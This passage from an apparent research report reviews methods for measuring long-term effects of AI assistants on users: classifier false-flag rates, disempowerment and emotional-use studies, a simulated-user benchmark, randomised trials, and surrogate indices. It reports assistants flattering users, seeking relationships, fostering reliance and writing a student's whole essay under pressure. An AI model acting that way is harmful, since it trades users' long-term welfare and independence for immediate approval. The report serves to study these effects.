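Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, about 8%, are correct. Using the share of flagged conversations as the rate of harm would overestimate that rate elevenfold.

A company that knew both error rates could correct for this with the same kind of formula that Milli and colleagues apply to complaints:

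```
rate of harm = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)
             = (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.1%
```

The estimate is very sensitive to the false-flag rate. Using 0.9% instead of 1% would double the estimate to 0.21%. Even if people checked 10,000 harmless conversations by hand, the 95% interval for the false-flag rate would run from about 0.8% to 1.2%, so the rate of harm could be anywhere from zero to 0.32%.

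Checking a sample of the flags takes less work. If people read 500 flagged conversations and found 42 of them harmful, the company would know that roughly 8% of its flags were correct. But this requires people to read private chats. *Who's in Charge?* took its labelled conversations from users who had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. These conversations may differ from ordinary ones.

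Opus must wrongly flag far fewer conversations than the classifier in this example. It rated only 0.076% of all conversations as severe for distorted beliefs, so at most 0.076% can be false flags. But if 0.038% were false flags, half of its severe ratings would be wrong, and 50 labelled conversations are far too few to rule that out.

OpenAI's figures on mental-health emergencies raise the same problem. In October 2025, it estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder, a technology news site, puts this at 560,000 people a week and reports OpenAI's caution that its numbers are rough. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 user in 1,400 would produce the same percentage even if no user had either condition.

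### A rise with several explanations

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied trends using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But it took place over several months, and a change caused only by the new models should have appeared more suddenly. Users also began to rate more conversations about high-risk subjects such as relationships. That can't be the whole explanation either, because the rate rose within those subjects too.

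Signs of vulnerability in users also increased. More vulnerable people may have started rating conversations, or users may have become more comfortable discussing their problems. Better models could also have changed which conversations people rate. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, including 400 because Claude failed at a task and 30 that are potentially disempowering. If improvements cut the failures to 100, the same 30 conversations would rise from 3% to 4.3% of the total. The researchers could not determine how much each explanation contributed.

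### Why users rate these conversations highly

For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations overall. Timing could explain part of the difference, because flagged conversations came disproportionately from months when ratings were generally higher. The overall thumbs-up rate rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, while disempowerment potential also became more common.

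Conversations in which users showed signs of actualised harm to their value judgements or actions received ratings well below average. This is unsurprising, because both categories by definition require the user to express regret or something similar. Actualised distortion of beliefs doesn't require regret, and those conversations received above-average ratings. For example, a user who has come to believe in a conspiracy may be grateful to the assistant for confirming it.

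The researchers also tested a preference model, which is trained on human judgements to score answers. Developers can use these scores to train an assistant. The researchers generated 360 conversations in which a bad answer could disempower the user, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. They then selected the answer that the preference model scored highest from a varying number of these. With more answers to choose from, the selection depends more strongly on what the preference model rewards.

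The standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, picked disempowering answers at about the same rate however many answers it had to choose from. A model that penalised disempowering answers would pick fewer of them as the number of options grew. Training an assistant to score well on the standard model would therefore probably do little to reduce such answers, at least on prompts like these. The prompts were artificial, however, and the model that labelled the answers sometimes gave different labels to the same advice because one version added a phrase like "but you know best".

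The researchers say their findings on preferences could mean that short-term ratings miss people's long-term interests, or that people have a robust desire to defer to an assistant. They also say that deferring isn't necessarily disempowering. A user who asks Claude to choose between two job offers may be avoiding a decision she will wish she had made herself, or she may be glad to hand it over.

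Asking her a year later would help to separate these interpretations, provided that the assistant had not also changed how she judged the choice.

### Emotional conversations on ChatGPT

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used a similar method to study emotional conversations. Five of their 25 classifiers detect broad themes, such as loneliness and dependence. The other 20 detect specific signs, such as a user expressing affection or the assistant using a pet name, and run only when a related broad theme is present.

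Researchers ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations in ChatGPT's voice mode, producing about 36 million labels. No human read the conversations, and the researchers kept only the labels. Every classifier flagged a larger share of conversations among heavy users than among randomly chosen users of voice mode. But even among about 6,000 heavy users, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, while a small group that an average over all users would obscure triggered some of them in more than half of their conversations.

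Conversation length can also distort such comparisons. For these data, the classifiers read each conversation as a whole. Another version reads messages one at a time and flags the conversation if any message qualifies. Phang and colleagues warn that this can produce more false flags in long conversations. If each message had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, that version would flag about 10% of harmless conversations with 10 messages and 63% of those with 100.

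Phang and colleagues compared the classifiers' results with survey answers to see whether they matched users' own views. They received 4,076 responses but could make this comparison for only about 400 respondents, who held most of their conversations in English. People who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations flagged for the broad themes, for affection and for seeking support.

This is some evidence that the classifiers detect how people relate to ChatGPT. It is weak evidence about welfare, because the survey questions covered how people saw and used ChatGPT, including whether they would be upset if its voice or personality changed, but not how well their lives were going.

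Phang and colleagues also followed heavy users for up to three months. For most, the share of flagged conversations stayed about the same or fell, but it rose for a small group. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or events in these users' lives had caused the increase.

OpenAI's title for the study's announcement, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), describes it fairly. Later studies, such as those of depression scores among ChatGPT users and of donated Character.AI chats, compared transcripts with measures closer to welfare, but they too found only associations.

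### Simulated users

Researchers can also generate the transcripts themselves, as Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) do in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. One language model played the users in conversations of up to six turns, and another judged whether the assistant showed a particular behaviour. The benchmark covers 809 behaviours, including desirable ones, such as encouraging a user to reflect on her own reasoning, and harmful ones, such as claiming to understand her better than anyone else does.

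Across 48,540 conversations, ten assistants showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of tests for desirable behaviour and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of tests for harmful behaviour. They did worst on learning and skill development, where the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The assistant first asked for the student's ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay.

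By these standards, giving the junior programmer finished code without explanation would probably count as a failure, but *Who's in Charge?* would probably screen out the conversation.

Simulation makes assistants easier to compare because they all face the same scenarios. It also reduces the rare-event problem. If about half of the conversations contain the harmful behaviour, about 99% of a classifier's flags are correct, assuming the same error rates as before. But the simulated users are designed to pressure the assistants, so Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn against treating failure rates as estimates of how often these behaviours occur in ordinary use.

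Some of the behaviours are hard for people to judge too. The automated judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. On four behaviours that several experts rated independently, pairs of experts agreed in only 44% to 73% of cases. They agreed least about whether an assistant had supported learning step by step, which is one of the behaviours that matter most for the junior programmer.

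Archiwaranguprok and colleagues state that ImpactBench measures behavioural proxies for human impact, not the outcomes themselves. Its simulated users have no lives outside the conversation, so an assistant could pass every test of respect for users' independence without making any real person more independent.

### After the conversation ends

A transcript contains only what real users choose to report about their lives. *Who's in Charge?* could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, and it didn't link conversations by the same person. It found actualised distortion of actions in 0.018% of conversations. If only one in ten users who regretted acting on Claude's advice came back to say so, the true figure would be 0.18%, assuming all the detected cases were real. The programmer's loss of skill over a year would be even harder to detect, because she might never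 mention it.

A transcript can also leave out the facts needed to judge whether the assistant's answer was right. The study's rating instructions include the example of a user who thinks her husband is poisoning her. If Claude treats the suspicion as very serious and urges her to leave immediately without verifying it, the instructions call for a severe rating. That rating may be correct in most such cases, but if her husband really is poisoning her, that advice could save her life.

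Even a complete record of what happened afterwards would not show what would have happened without the assistant. A user who sends a breakup message that Claude wrote may regret it, but she might have written a crueller one herself. Someone who discusses a crisis with an assistant might otherwise have called a friend or told nobody.

Comparing transcripts can be misleading when users choose how they talk to the assistant. In a preliminary sample of ordinary use, Phang and colleagues found that most of their classifiers for emotional content flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations. But when they randomly assigned people to voice or text in an accompanying trial, they found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional conversations. In ordinary use, people who wanted emotional conversations had probably been more likely to choose voice.

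## Trials that measure users after the conversation

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference too large to be chance must come from the assistant. Phang and colleagues had seen a large difference between voice and text users in ordinary use, but it did not reappear when they randomly assigned people to voice or text.

Researchers still have to choose what to compare the assistant with and how long to wait before measuring. Some participants drop out after assignment, and the rest usually decide how much to use the assistant. Trials of AI assistants have faced all of these problems.

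### Advice that people follow

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. In eight versions, people discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. These versions varied in whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether the instructions asked for actionable advice, and whether the model could see personal details. In the ninth, people talked about their hobbies. About 95% of participants answered a follow-up survey two to three weeks later.

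Of those who had discussed a problem, 76% said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% of the hobby group. But their well-being, measured by a single score combining ten questionnaires, did not improve more than the hobby group's. Right after the conversation, the advice group's score had changed by 0.09 less than the hobby group's. At follow-up, the difference was 0.02, with a 95% interval from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better for the advice group.

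That interval is narrow enough to make a large average advantage over hobby talk unlikely. But everyone in the trial had one kind of conversation or the other, so we can't tell from this comparison whether both kinds helped or neither did.

Comparing against the hobby group also prevents two mistakes. Between 6% and 8% of people in each group developed clinically meaningful symptoms of depression or anxiety by the follow-up. A company that had tracked only the people who received advice might have blamed the advice for these symptoms. It might also have concluded that the advice worked, because people who followed it improved by 0.11 more than those who didn't. The corresponding gap in the hobby group was larger, at 0.17. People chose whether to follow the advice, and someone who is ready to change her life may both act on a suggestion and feel better for other reasons.

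Asking people directly would not have corrected this. At follow-up, Luettgau and colleagues asked people whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not, regardless of the kind of conversation.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) recorded a decision about real money rather than relying on participants' reports of what they had done. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The study analysed 572 people, including those who acted as advisers.

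| Adviser | Average donation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.8 | £21.9 to £29.7 |
| Another participant | £28.3 | £24.5 to £32.2 |
| None | £30.4 | £26.2 to £34.5 |

People rated ChatGPT as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by 0.9 to 1 standard deviation. Donations did not differ significantly between the groups. The paper's title states that neither kind of advice changes behaviour, which is stronger than the data support. Compared with no advice, ChatGPT's advice could plausibly have lowered the average donation by as much as £10, a third of the average gift, or raised it by as much as £1.

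ChatGPT may have had little effect because it adapted to the people it was advising. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.7, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.9. But when Maier and colleagues asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, so testing the model alone would have been a poor way to predict its advice.

Most people in the first trial said they had followed AI advice, while people in the second hardly changed what they did. Both findings can hold, because someone can follow advice by doing what they had already planned, especially if the adviser tends to agree with them. In the donation study, ChatGPT affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. That study measured a decision made straight after the chat, so it is evidence about persuasion but provides little evidence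 about welfare.

### Assigned condition and chosen use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of 981 people. Participants were assigned to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The trial measured loneliness, time spent socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

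*Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a joint statement by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab on the trial's first results, linked personal conversations to greater loneliness, and voice to better well-being when people used it briefly. But the trial's updated abstract reports no significant effects from any assigned condition. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more still had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

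Nobody assigned the amount of use, so this last result is observational even though it comes from a randomised trial. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on loneliness. Half of 1,000 participants score 3 on a loneliness scale and half score 1, and 80% of the lonelier half become heavy users, compared with 20% of the others:

| | Lonelier people | Others | Average loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 400 | 100 | 2.6 |
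| Light users | 100 | 400 | 1.4 |

Heavy users are 1.2 points lonelier in this example, and randomly assigning everyone to voice or text would not change that gap. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would remove it, but could not account for people who became lonelier during the study. The year-long study of Character.AI users has the same limitation.

To measure the effect of use, researchers have to change how much people use the chatbot. They could send reminders to a random half of the participants. Suppose the reminders raise the share of heavy users from 30% to 50%, and average loneliness in that half is 0.1 points higher. If the reminders affect loneliness only by increasing use, and nobody uses the chatbot less because of them, then the whole difference comes from the 20% of people whom the reminders turned into heavy users:

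```
effect of heavy use = 0.1 / (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.5 points
```

The estimate applies only to people whom a reminder can persuade. It also depends on an exclusion restriction, as the survey with two invitations does. That restriction fails if the reminders themselves make people feel watched or pitied.

The lack of significant effects from the assigned conditions is also limited evidence that the conditions made no difference. With about 327 people in each of the three modes, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations between two of them, and a lower chance after correcting for the number of outcomes. It would often miss smaller effects. Because every condition involved a chatbot, the trial could not show whether people would have been better off without one.

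### Warmth and flattery over several weeks

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) randomly varied how warm a chatbot was and how often people used it. The researchers made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity. The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, talked about itself and sought a relationship with the user. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered a survey a month later.

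These are the average differences between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions in the main trial, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | +11 |
| How engaging, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful, average over the month | +0.2 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |

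The warm versions became 0.17 points less engaging with each session and the cold ones 0.19 points more engaging, which removes about 7 points of the original 11-point gap over 19 sessions. Training on first-day ratings would therefore overstate how much people like warmth once they are used to it. Sadness when the conversations ended instead increased over the month, faster for the warm versions, although most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access.

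Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation between liking and wanting. Growing attachment is not necessarily bad, since in a good friendship the early excitement also fades while attachment deepens. But people in this trial also felt less understood as the weeks went on, and the researchers found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health from four weeks of use. Both appeal and attachment peaked at moderate warmth, so a trial that compared only the two extremes would have underestimated how attached people can become.

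Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery had no neutral condition. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without taking sides. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. People with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it in 12 sessions over three weeks.

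After each session, people with the flattering chatbot felt more understood, rated the conversation as more helpful and were in a better mood than those with the neutral one. Over the three weeks, though, they reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale, d = 0.20). The session ratings therefore favoured the chatbot with the worse later outcome, and so did people's choices in a separate experiment, in which 500 people tried all three chatbots and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one.

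The effect is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered this outcome as exploratory. Drop-out probably doesn't explain it. About 15.7% of people with a chatbot left the study. Suppose that rate applied to both the flattering and neutral groups, and the neutral group's dropouts resembled those who stayed. To cancel the difference, the flattering group's dropouts would have to be 0.19/0.157, or 1.2 points, more satisfied than those who stayed, which is well over one standard deviation. Comparisons with the group that had no chatbot are less reliable, because only 10% of that group left.

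The lower satisfaction is harder to interpret. People with the flattering chatbot did not spend measurably less time with others. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that being understood so easily raises the standard by which people judge each other. If so, their friendships may be as good as before even though they enjoy them less. Under hedonism that would be a loss, but under an objective list theory it might not be one until a friendship suffers. This explanation is less certain than the effect on satisfaction, because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random but could not assign how understood people felt.

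### Changes that every group shares

Personalisation might strengthen these effects, since a chatbot that remembers someone can seem more like a friend. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) had people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a long survey, and a third had no personal information. The analysis covers 992 people. About 10% of those who completed the first session dropped out, at similar rates in each group.

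Over the five days, people in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and to find it more useful and competent, to about the same extent. Those with the memory-based or unpersonalised chatbot became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Those whose chatbot had a survey profile did not, and at the end they were more comfortable asking experts than the unpersonalised group was (d = 0.29).

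Akbulut and colleagues attribute the changes common to all groups to repeated exposure. But random assignment supports only comparisons between groups, and every group had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether chatbots caused these changes. Five days of thinking about difficult relationships, or answering the same questions, might have produced similar changes. A group that wrote about the same topics in a diary would have helped distinguish these explanations.

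The groups can also differ in more than the feature being tested. The memory-based chatbot had nothing to remember in the first session, yet after that session its users were less inclined to take its advice than the unpersonalised group (d = −0.35). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its instructions on how to personalise, which the unpersonalised chatbot did not have, may explain the difference.

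The other trials also found that personalisation had little or no effect. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, giving the model access to earlier conversations did not affect how appealing people found it. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, giving the chatbot access to personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also raised later well-being by 0.05 compared with advice given without those details, but not above the level of the hobby group. None of these chatbots had close to two years of a user's history.

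### What people can do once the help stops

For the junior programmer, the important outcome is what she can do alone. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, distinguish what a person produces with an assistant from the state she carries into her next task. They define the assistant's effect on that state by comparing two histories of use after the same delay. In this report's notation, with the delay written as τ:

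```
effect at τ = average S at τ after history a − average S at τ after history b
```

This is close to Δ, but it covers one aspect of the user's state at one moment, while Δ adds up welfare over a whole period.

They reanalysed the school mathematics experiment that Yao cites, which had appeared to show that a standard ChatGPT interface raised practice grades and lowered exam grades. The data contain 2,848 observations of students in 44 classrooms. The effects below are in percentage points of the maximum grade, compared with students who had no AI:

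| Assistant during practice | Practice grade (95% interval) | Unaided exam grade (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard interface | +13.7 (4.6 to 22.8) | −5.4 (−12.4 to 1.5) |
| Tutor that gave hints | +36.1 (27.5 to 44.7) | −0.4 (−4.2 to 3.3) |

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues' estimates match the original ones, but their intervals are wider. The experimenters assigned whole classrooms, and students in the same classroom share a teacher and a timetable, so thousands of observations provide much less information than the same number of independent ones would. Also, six of the 13 classrooms with the standard interface had teachers who taught no class in another group. After correcting for the small number of classrooms, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues could no longer distinguish the fall in exam grades from zero.

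The gains during practice are clear, but a 36-point gain with the tutor was followed by no detectable gain on the exam. Students took the exam minutes after practising, so the experiment provides little evidence of what they could do a month later, let alone a year later.

A single test score can also hide changes in opposite directions. In another experiment, 86 medical students practised diagnosis either alone or with a simulated AI that was usually right but consistently wrong about one type of case. Those who used the AI apparently learned both its rule and its mistake. When they later worked alone, they made almost no errors on the other cases, compared with 2% for students who had practised alone, but their error rate on the type the AI had got wrong was 26%, compared with 1%.

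Sometimes a higher test score isn't clear evidence of learning. Medical students who received feedback after each AI-assisted case later identified 55.8% of cases that followed a hidden rule, while students who received only advice identified 48.0%. But the correct answer in all of those cases was "positive", so the feedback group might just have become more likely to answer "positive". That group did worse on cases that followed known rules, and the two groups' overall accuracy was nearly the same.

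Some benefits last for months. In an experiment with 375 people who held false beliefs about psychology, a personalised AI dialogue initially reduced those beliefs more than a textbook explanation did. Two months later, both groups were still doing better than people who had had a neutral conversation with an AI. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues caution that when a gap between groups shrinks, the leading group may have forgotten some of what it learned, or the other group may have caught up.

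### A trial for the junior programmer

Suppose a company runs the experiment suggested earlier, comparing hints with finished code among programmers who want to learn to work alone, and tests everyone without AI at the end. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, it needs roughly this many people in each group:

```
n = 16 / d²
```

Detecting an effect of 0.2, the size that Ibrahim and colleagues found for social satisfaction, would require 400 programmers in each group. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would require 1,600. If programmers share answers with their teammates, the company should assign whole teams to each group. It would then need more people, for the same reason that classrooms made the school experiment less precise.

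Some programmers assigned to receive hints will get finished code from another assistant instead. Suppose 40% of the hint group do this and gain nothing, while hints raise the unaided scores of the rest by 10 points. The average difference between the two groups is then 6 points. Leaving out the 40% could bias the comparison, because the people who persist with hints may be more motivated to begin with, and the company can't tell who in the other group would have persisted. The 6-point difference is also the figure the company needs if it is deciding on a default, because its users will be just as free to use another assistant.

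Programmers who hate the hints may also leave the study. If the company tests only those who stay, the hints will probably look better than they are. The company should offer to pay people for the final test even if they have stopped using the assistant.

A trial's result could depend on its length. In the earlier example, where hints overtake finished code after seven months, a four-week trial would favour finished code. The trials of companionship and flattery lasted at most four weeks. Forecasting effects after a trial ends requires further assumptions.

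### Trials, field studies and simulated users

Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, compare three ways of studying people's long-term use of AI:

| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Isolates the effect of a chosen behaviour, using tested questionnaires | Usually lasts weeks, people drop out, and they may act differently because they know researchers are watching |
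| Field study | Covers ordinary use by many kinds of people | Cannot separate the assistant's effect from other causes, and companies hold most of the data |
| Simulated users | Can explore harmful situations cheaply without exposing anyone to them | Become unrealistic over long periods, reproduce stereotypes and miss risks absent from the training data |

Trials are also more likely than large field studies to miss rare harms. Suppose an assistant seriously harms 1 user in 1,000. A trial that gives it to 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody who is harmed, and one or two cases would be impossible to distinguish from ordinary misfortune. A field study of a million users would include about 1,000 such people, although it couldn't establish what had harmed them. Dividing a trial's participants into many subgroups is a poor substitute, because 20 independent comparisons with no real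 effects will produce, on average, one result that is significant at the 5% level. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) warn in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that an average can hide a harmed group and that a badly designed search for such groups can produce false findings.

Trials also change how people use an assistant. Kirk and colleagues assigned people to daily conversations, many of them emotional, whereas OpenAI and MIT Media Lab found that most ordinary ChatGPT conversations contain no signs of emotional engagement. A trial like Kirk's can show how such assigned conversations affect the people who have them, but estimating the effect on all users also requires field data on how many people have emotional conversations and how often. People who choose to have emotional conversations may also respond differently from people assigned to them.

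Timing is another reason to combine methods. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions signs of poor mental health ten times. This may be curiosity if it happens in one conversation, but a sign of growing risk if it is spread over ten weekly conversations, even if the amount of text is the same. Long-term field data can show how often the second pattern occurs. Researchers could then use simulated users to look for replies that make it worse, and test safer alternatives in a trial with real people.

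### Conflicting results and older models

Several trials appear to conflict because they compared different things. The experiment with 12,000 French adults suggested that talking to a chatbot could leave people lonelier. Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of assigned condition on loneliness, but they compared kinds of chatbot with one another, so all of the chatbots could have made people lonelier, or less lonely. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant effect of a companion chatbot on social health, but with 183 people their trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations, twice the size of the effect that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

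The results on skill differ more. Access to an assistant raised unaided scores in the trial of skill formation described earlier, but neither assistant in the school experiment produced a detectable gain. The trials differed in subject matter, participants and tests, so there is no reason to expect a single effect of AI use on learning.

The trials are more consistent on immediate reactions, which poorly predicted later outcomes. People preferred the flattering chatbot but afterwards enjoyed other people's company less. They found the warm chatbot more engaging at first, but it had no discernible benefit to their health after a month. The school tutor raised practice grades by 36 points but did not measurably raise exam grades. These results don't show that liking an assistant is a bad sign, since in most of these cases the later outcome did not detectably differ.

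Many of these trials used models that are now old, and results that depend on the quality of the help may not hold for newer ones. GPT-4o's advice did not improve well-being more than talk about hobbies did, but a newer model might give better advice. Similarly, METR's later experiment with newer coding tools did not reproduce the slowdown found in its earlier experiment.

Findings about manner probably apply better to newer models, as long as those models behave similarly. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had become more relationship-seeking by about one point a year on a 10-point scale. On the scale used to adjust Llama in the trial, which runs from −1 to +1, the median 2025 model would be at 0.28. The trial therefore covered the warmth of typical recent models, including the moderate range where attachment was strongest. Flattery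 also persists, since ChatGPT-5.5 often affirmed people's donation plans.

Better models could widen the gap between a programmer's assisted and unaided work, because a stronger assistant improves her finished code but does not make a test without AI any easier. The students in the school experiment had to work through their practice problems with the assistant, whereas a programmer who hands over a whole task may get no practice. The school experiment cannot show how a year of that would affect her skill.

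## Predicting late outcomes from early signals

A trial that tests programmers after a year may deliver its results too late to be useful. If a company releases a new model every four months, it will have released three newer models by the time the results for one arrive. It will have had to decide on each of them with perhaps four weeks of data, so it needs a way to use those four weeks to predict the one-year outcome.

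Online platforms have had this problem for years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The platforms typically run experiments for between three days and three months, but they care about results over quarters or years. They therefore rely on surrogates, early measurements that predict how a change will affect a later outcome.

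### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into a single prediction. Their method needs two sets of data. One covers past users, with both their early signals and their late outcomes. The other comes from a new experiment that is too recent to have late outcomes. The method has three steps:

1. Among past users, estimate the average late outcome for each combination of early signals. This function is the surrogate index.
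2. Apply the index to everyone in both arms of the new experiment, which gives each person a predicted late outcome.
3. Subtract the average prediction in one arm from the average in the other.

```
index(s) = E[late outcome | early signals = s], learned from past users
predicted effect = average index with new model − average index with old model
```

For example, suppose a company has measured how much programmers progressed in unaided work over a year. Among past users, average progress was 1 unit plus 0.5 units for each point of their average rating in the first month. In a new experiment, ratings average 4.0 with the old model and 4.4 with the new one. The index predicts 3.0 units of progress with the old model and 3.2 with the new one, a gain of 0.2.

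This prediction equals the true average effect under three assumptions:

- Assignment in the new experiment is random, or as good as random once the analyst has adjusted for what people were like beforehand.
- The early signals carry the whole effect. If two groups of users have the same early signals, knowing which model each group had must not help to predict their late outcomes. This is called surrogacy.
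- The relation learned in the past still holds, so people with given early signals have the same late outcomes in the new experiment as in the past data. This is called comparability.

The company can guarantee the first assumption by assigning models at random. Athey and colleagues prove that it cannot tell from the two datasets whether the other two assumptions are false, because neither dataset includes both which model people had and their long-term outcomes.

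### Job training in California

Athey and colleagues tested the method on an experiment whose late results were already known. In the late 1980s, a California program called GAIN helped randomly chosen welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, 4,405 people were in the program and 1,040 in the comparison group. Over the next nine years, the program raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

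Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's late outcomes and tried to predict this effect. They built the index from 13,725 people in three other places, without using the information about who had been in the program there. The early signals were employment, earnings and welfare payments in each quarter. The table compares the index with a simpler forecast, which assumes that the average effect so far will last:

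| Quarters of early data | Effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index's estimate was within 0.3 points of the nine-year effect, while the simple forecast was nearly twice that effect. The program's early gains faded, and the index accounted for this because it was fitted to data from the other places on how well early employment predicts employment over nine years.

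Restoring the late outcomes also let Athey and colleagues test the assumptions. Among Riverside residents with the same signals in the first quarter, employment over the nine years was still 5.2 points higher for those in the program, so signals from the first quarter alone missed most of the effect. Among residents with the same signals over the first six quarters, the difference was 0.4 points and not statistically significant.

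The comparability assumption failed even with six quarters of data. Among people with the same early record and background, the employment rate over the nine years was 1.1 percentage points lower in Riverside than elsewhere. The predicted treatment effect was still accurate, perhaps because a gap that is the same in the treatment and control groups disappears when we subtract one group's average from the other's.

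The result depends heavily on these assumptions. Without surrogacy, the six-quarter data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, and without comparability the range is −7.6 to +19.4. Both ranges include zero, so neither establishes whether the program helped.

GAIN was also a favourable case because its early signals included early employment, a short-run version of the outcome itself. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms often find it hard to find a better proxy than the short-run version of the metric they care about. Chat logs contain no short-run version of unaided skill, so a company that wants one would have to give programmers a short test after four weeks, without the assistant.

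### When ratings rise and progress falls

The index predicted that the new model would add 0.2 units of progress. Suppose the new model also writes more of the code itself, so programmers practise less. This costs them 0.3 units of progress but doesn't affect their ratings:

```
through ratings:   0.4 × 0.5 = +0.2
through practice:              −0.3
true effect:                   −0.1
```

Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. The treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule it out. Higher values of the surrogate must go with better outcomes, the treatment must not lower the surrogate anywhere in its distribution, and among people with the same surrogate value, the treatment must not make the outcome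 worse. The third condition fails here because programmers who rate the new model 4 progress 0.3 units less than those who rate the old model 4.

*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that a strong correlation between the surrogate and the outcome does not rule out the surrogate paradox. Even if ratings predicted progress almost perfectly among past users, the index would still miss the 0.3 units lost through practice.

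Recording practice as well as ratings would help. Suppose that, among past users who gave the same rating, each weekly hour of unaided coding was associated with 0.3 more units of progress, and that the new model reduces practice by one hour a week. An index that uses both ratings and practice predicts 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, which is correct. Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. Clicks predict purchases when advertisements are informative, but clickbait attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index reduces the error.

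Surrogacy can fail even when the early signals carry the whole effect, because something else may influence both the signals and the outcome. This can make predicted effects too large (*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, 2024). For example, motivated programmers may give higher ratings and also learn more. Suppose programmers who give ratings one point higher make 0.5 units more progress, but 0.4 of that is due to motivation and raising someone's rating by a point adds only 0.1. If a new model raises ratings by 0.4 points, the predicted gain is 0.2 units, but the true gain is 0.04.

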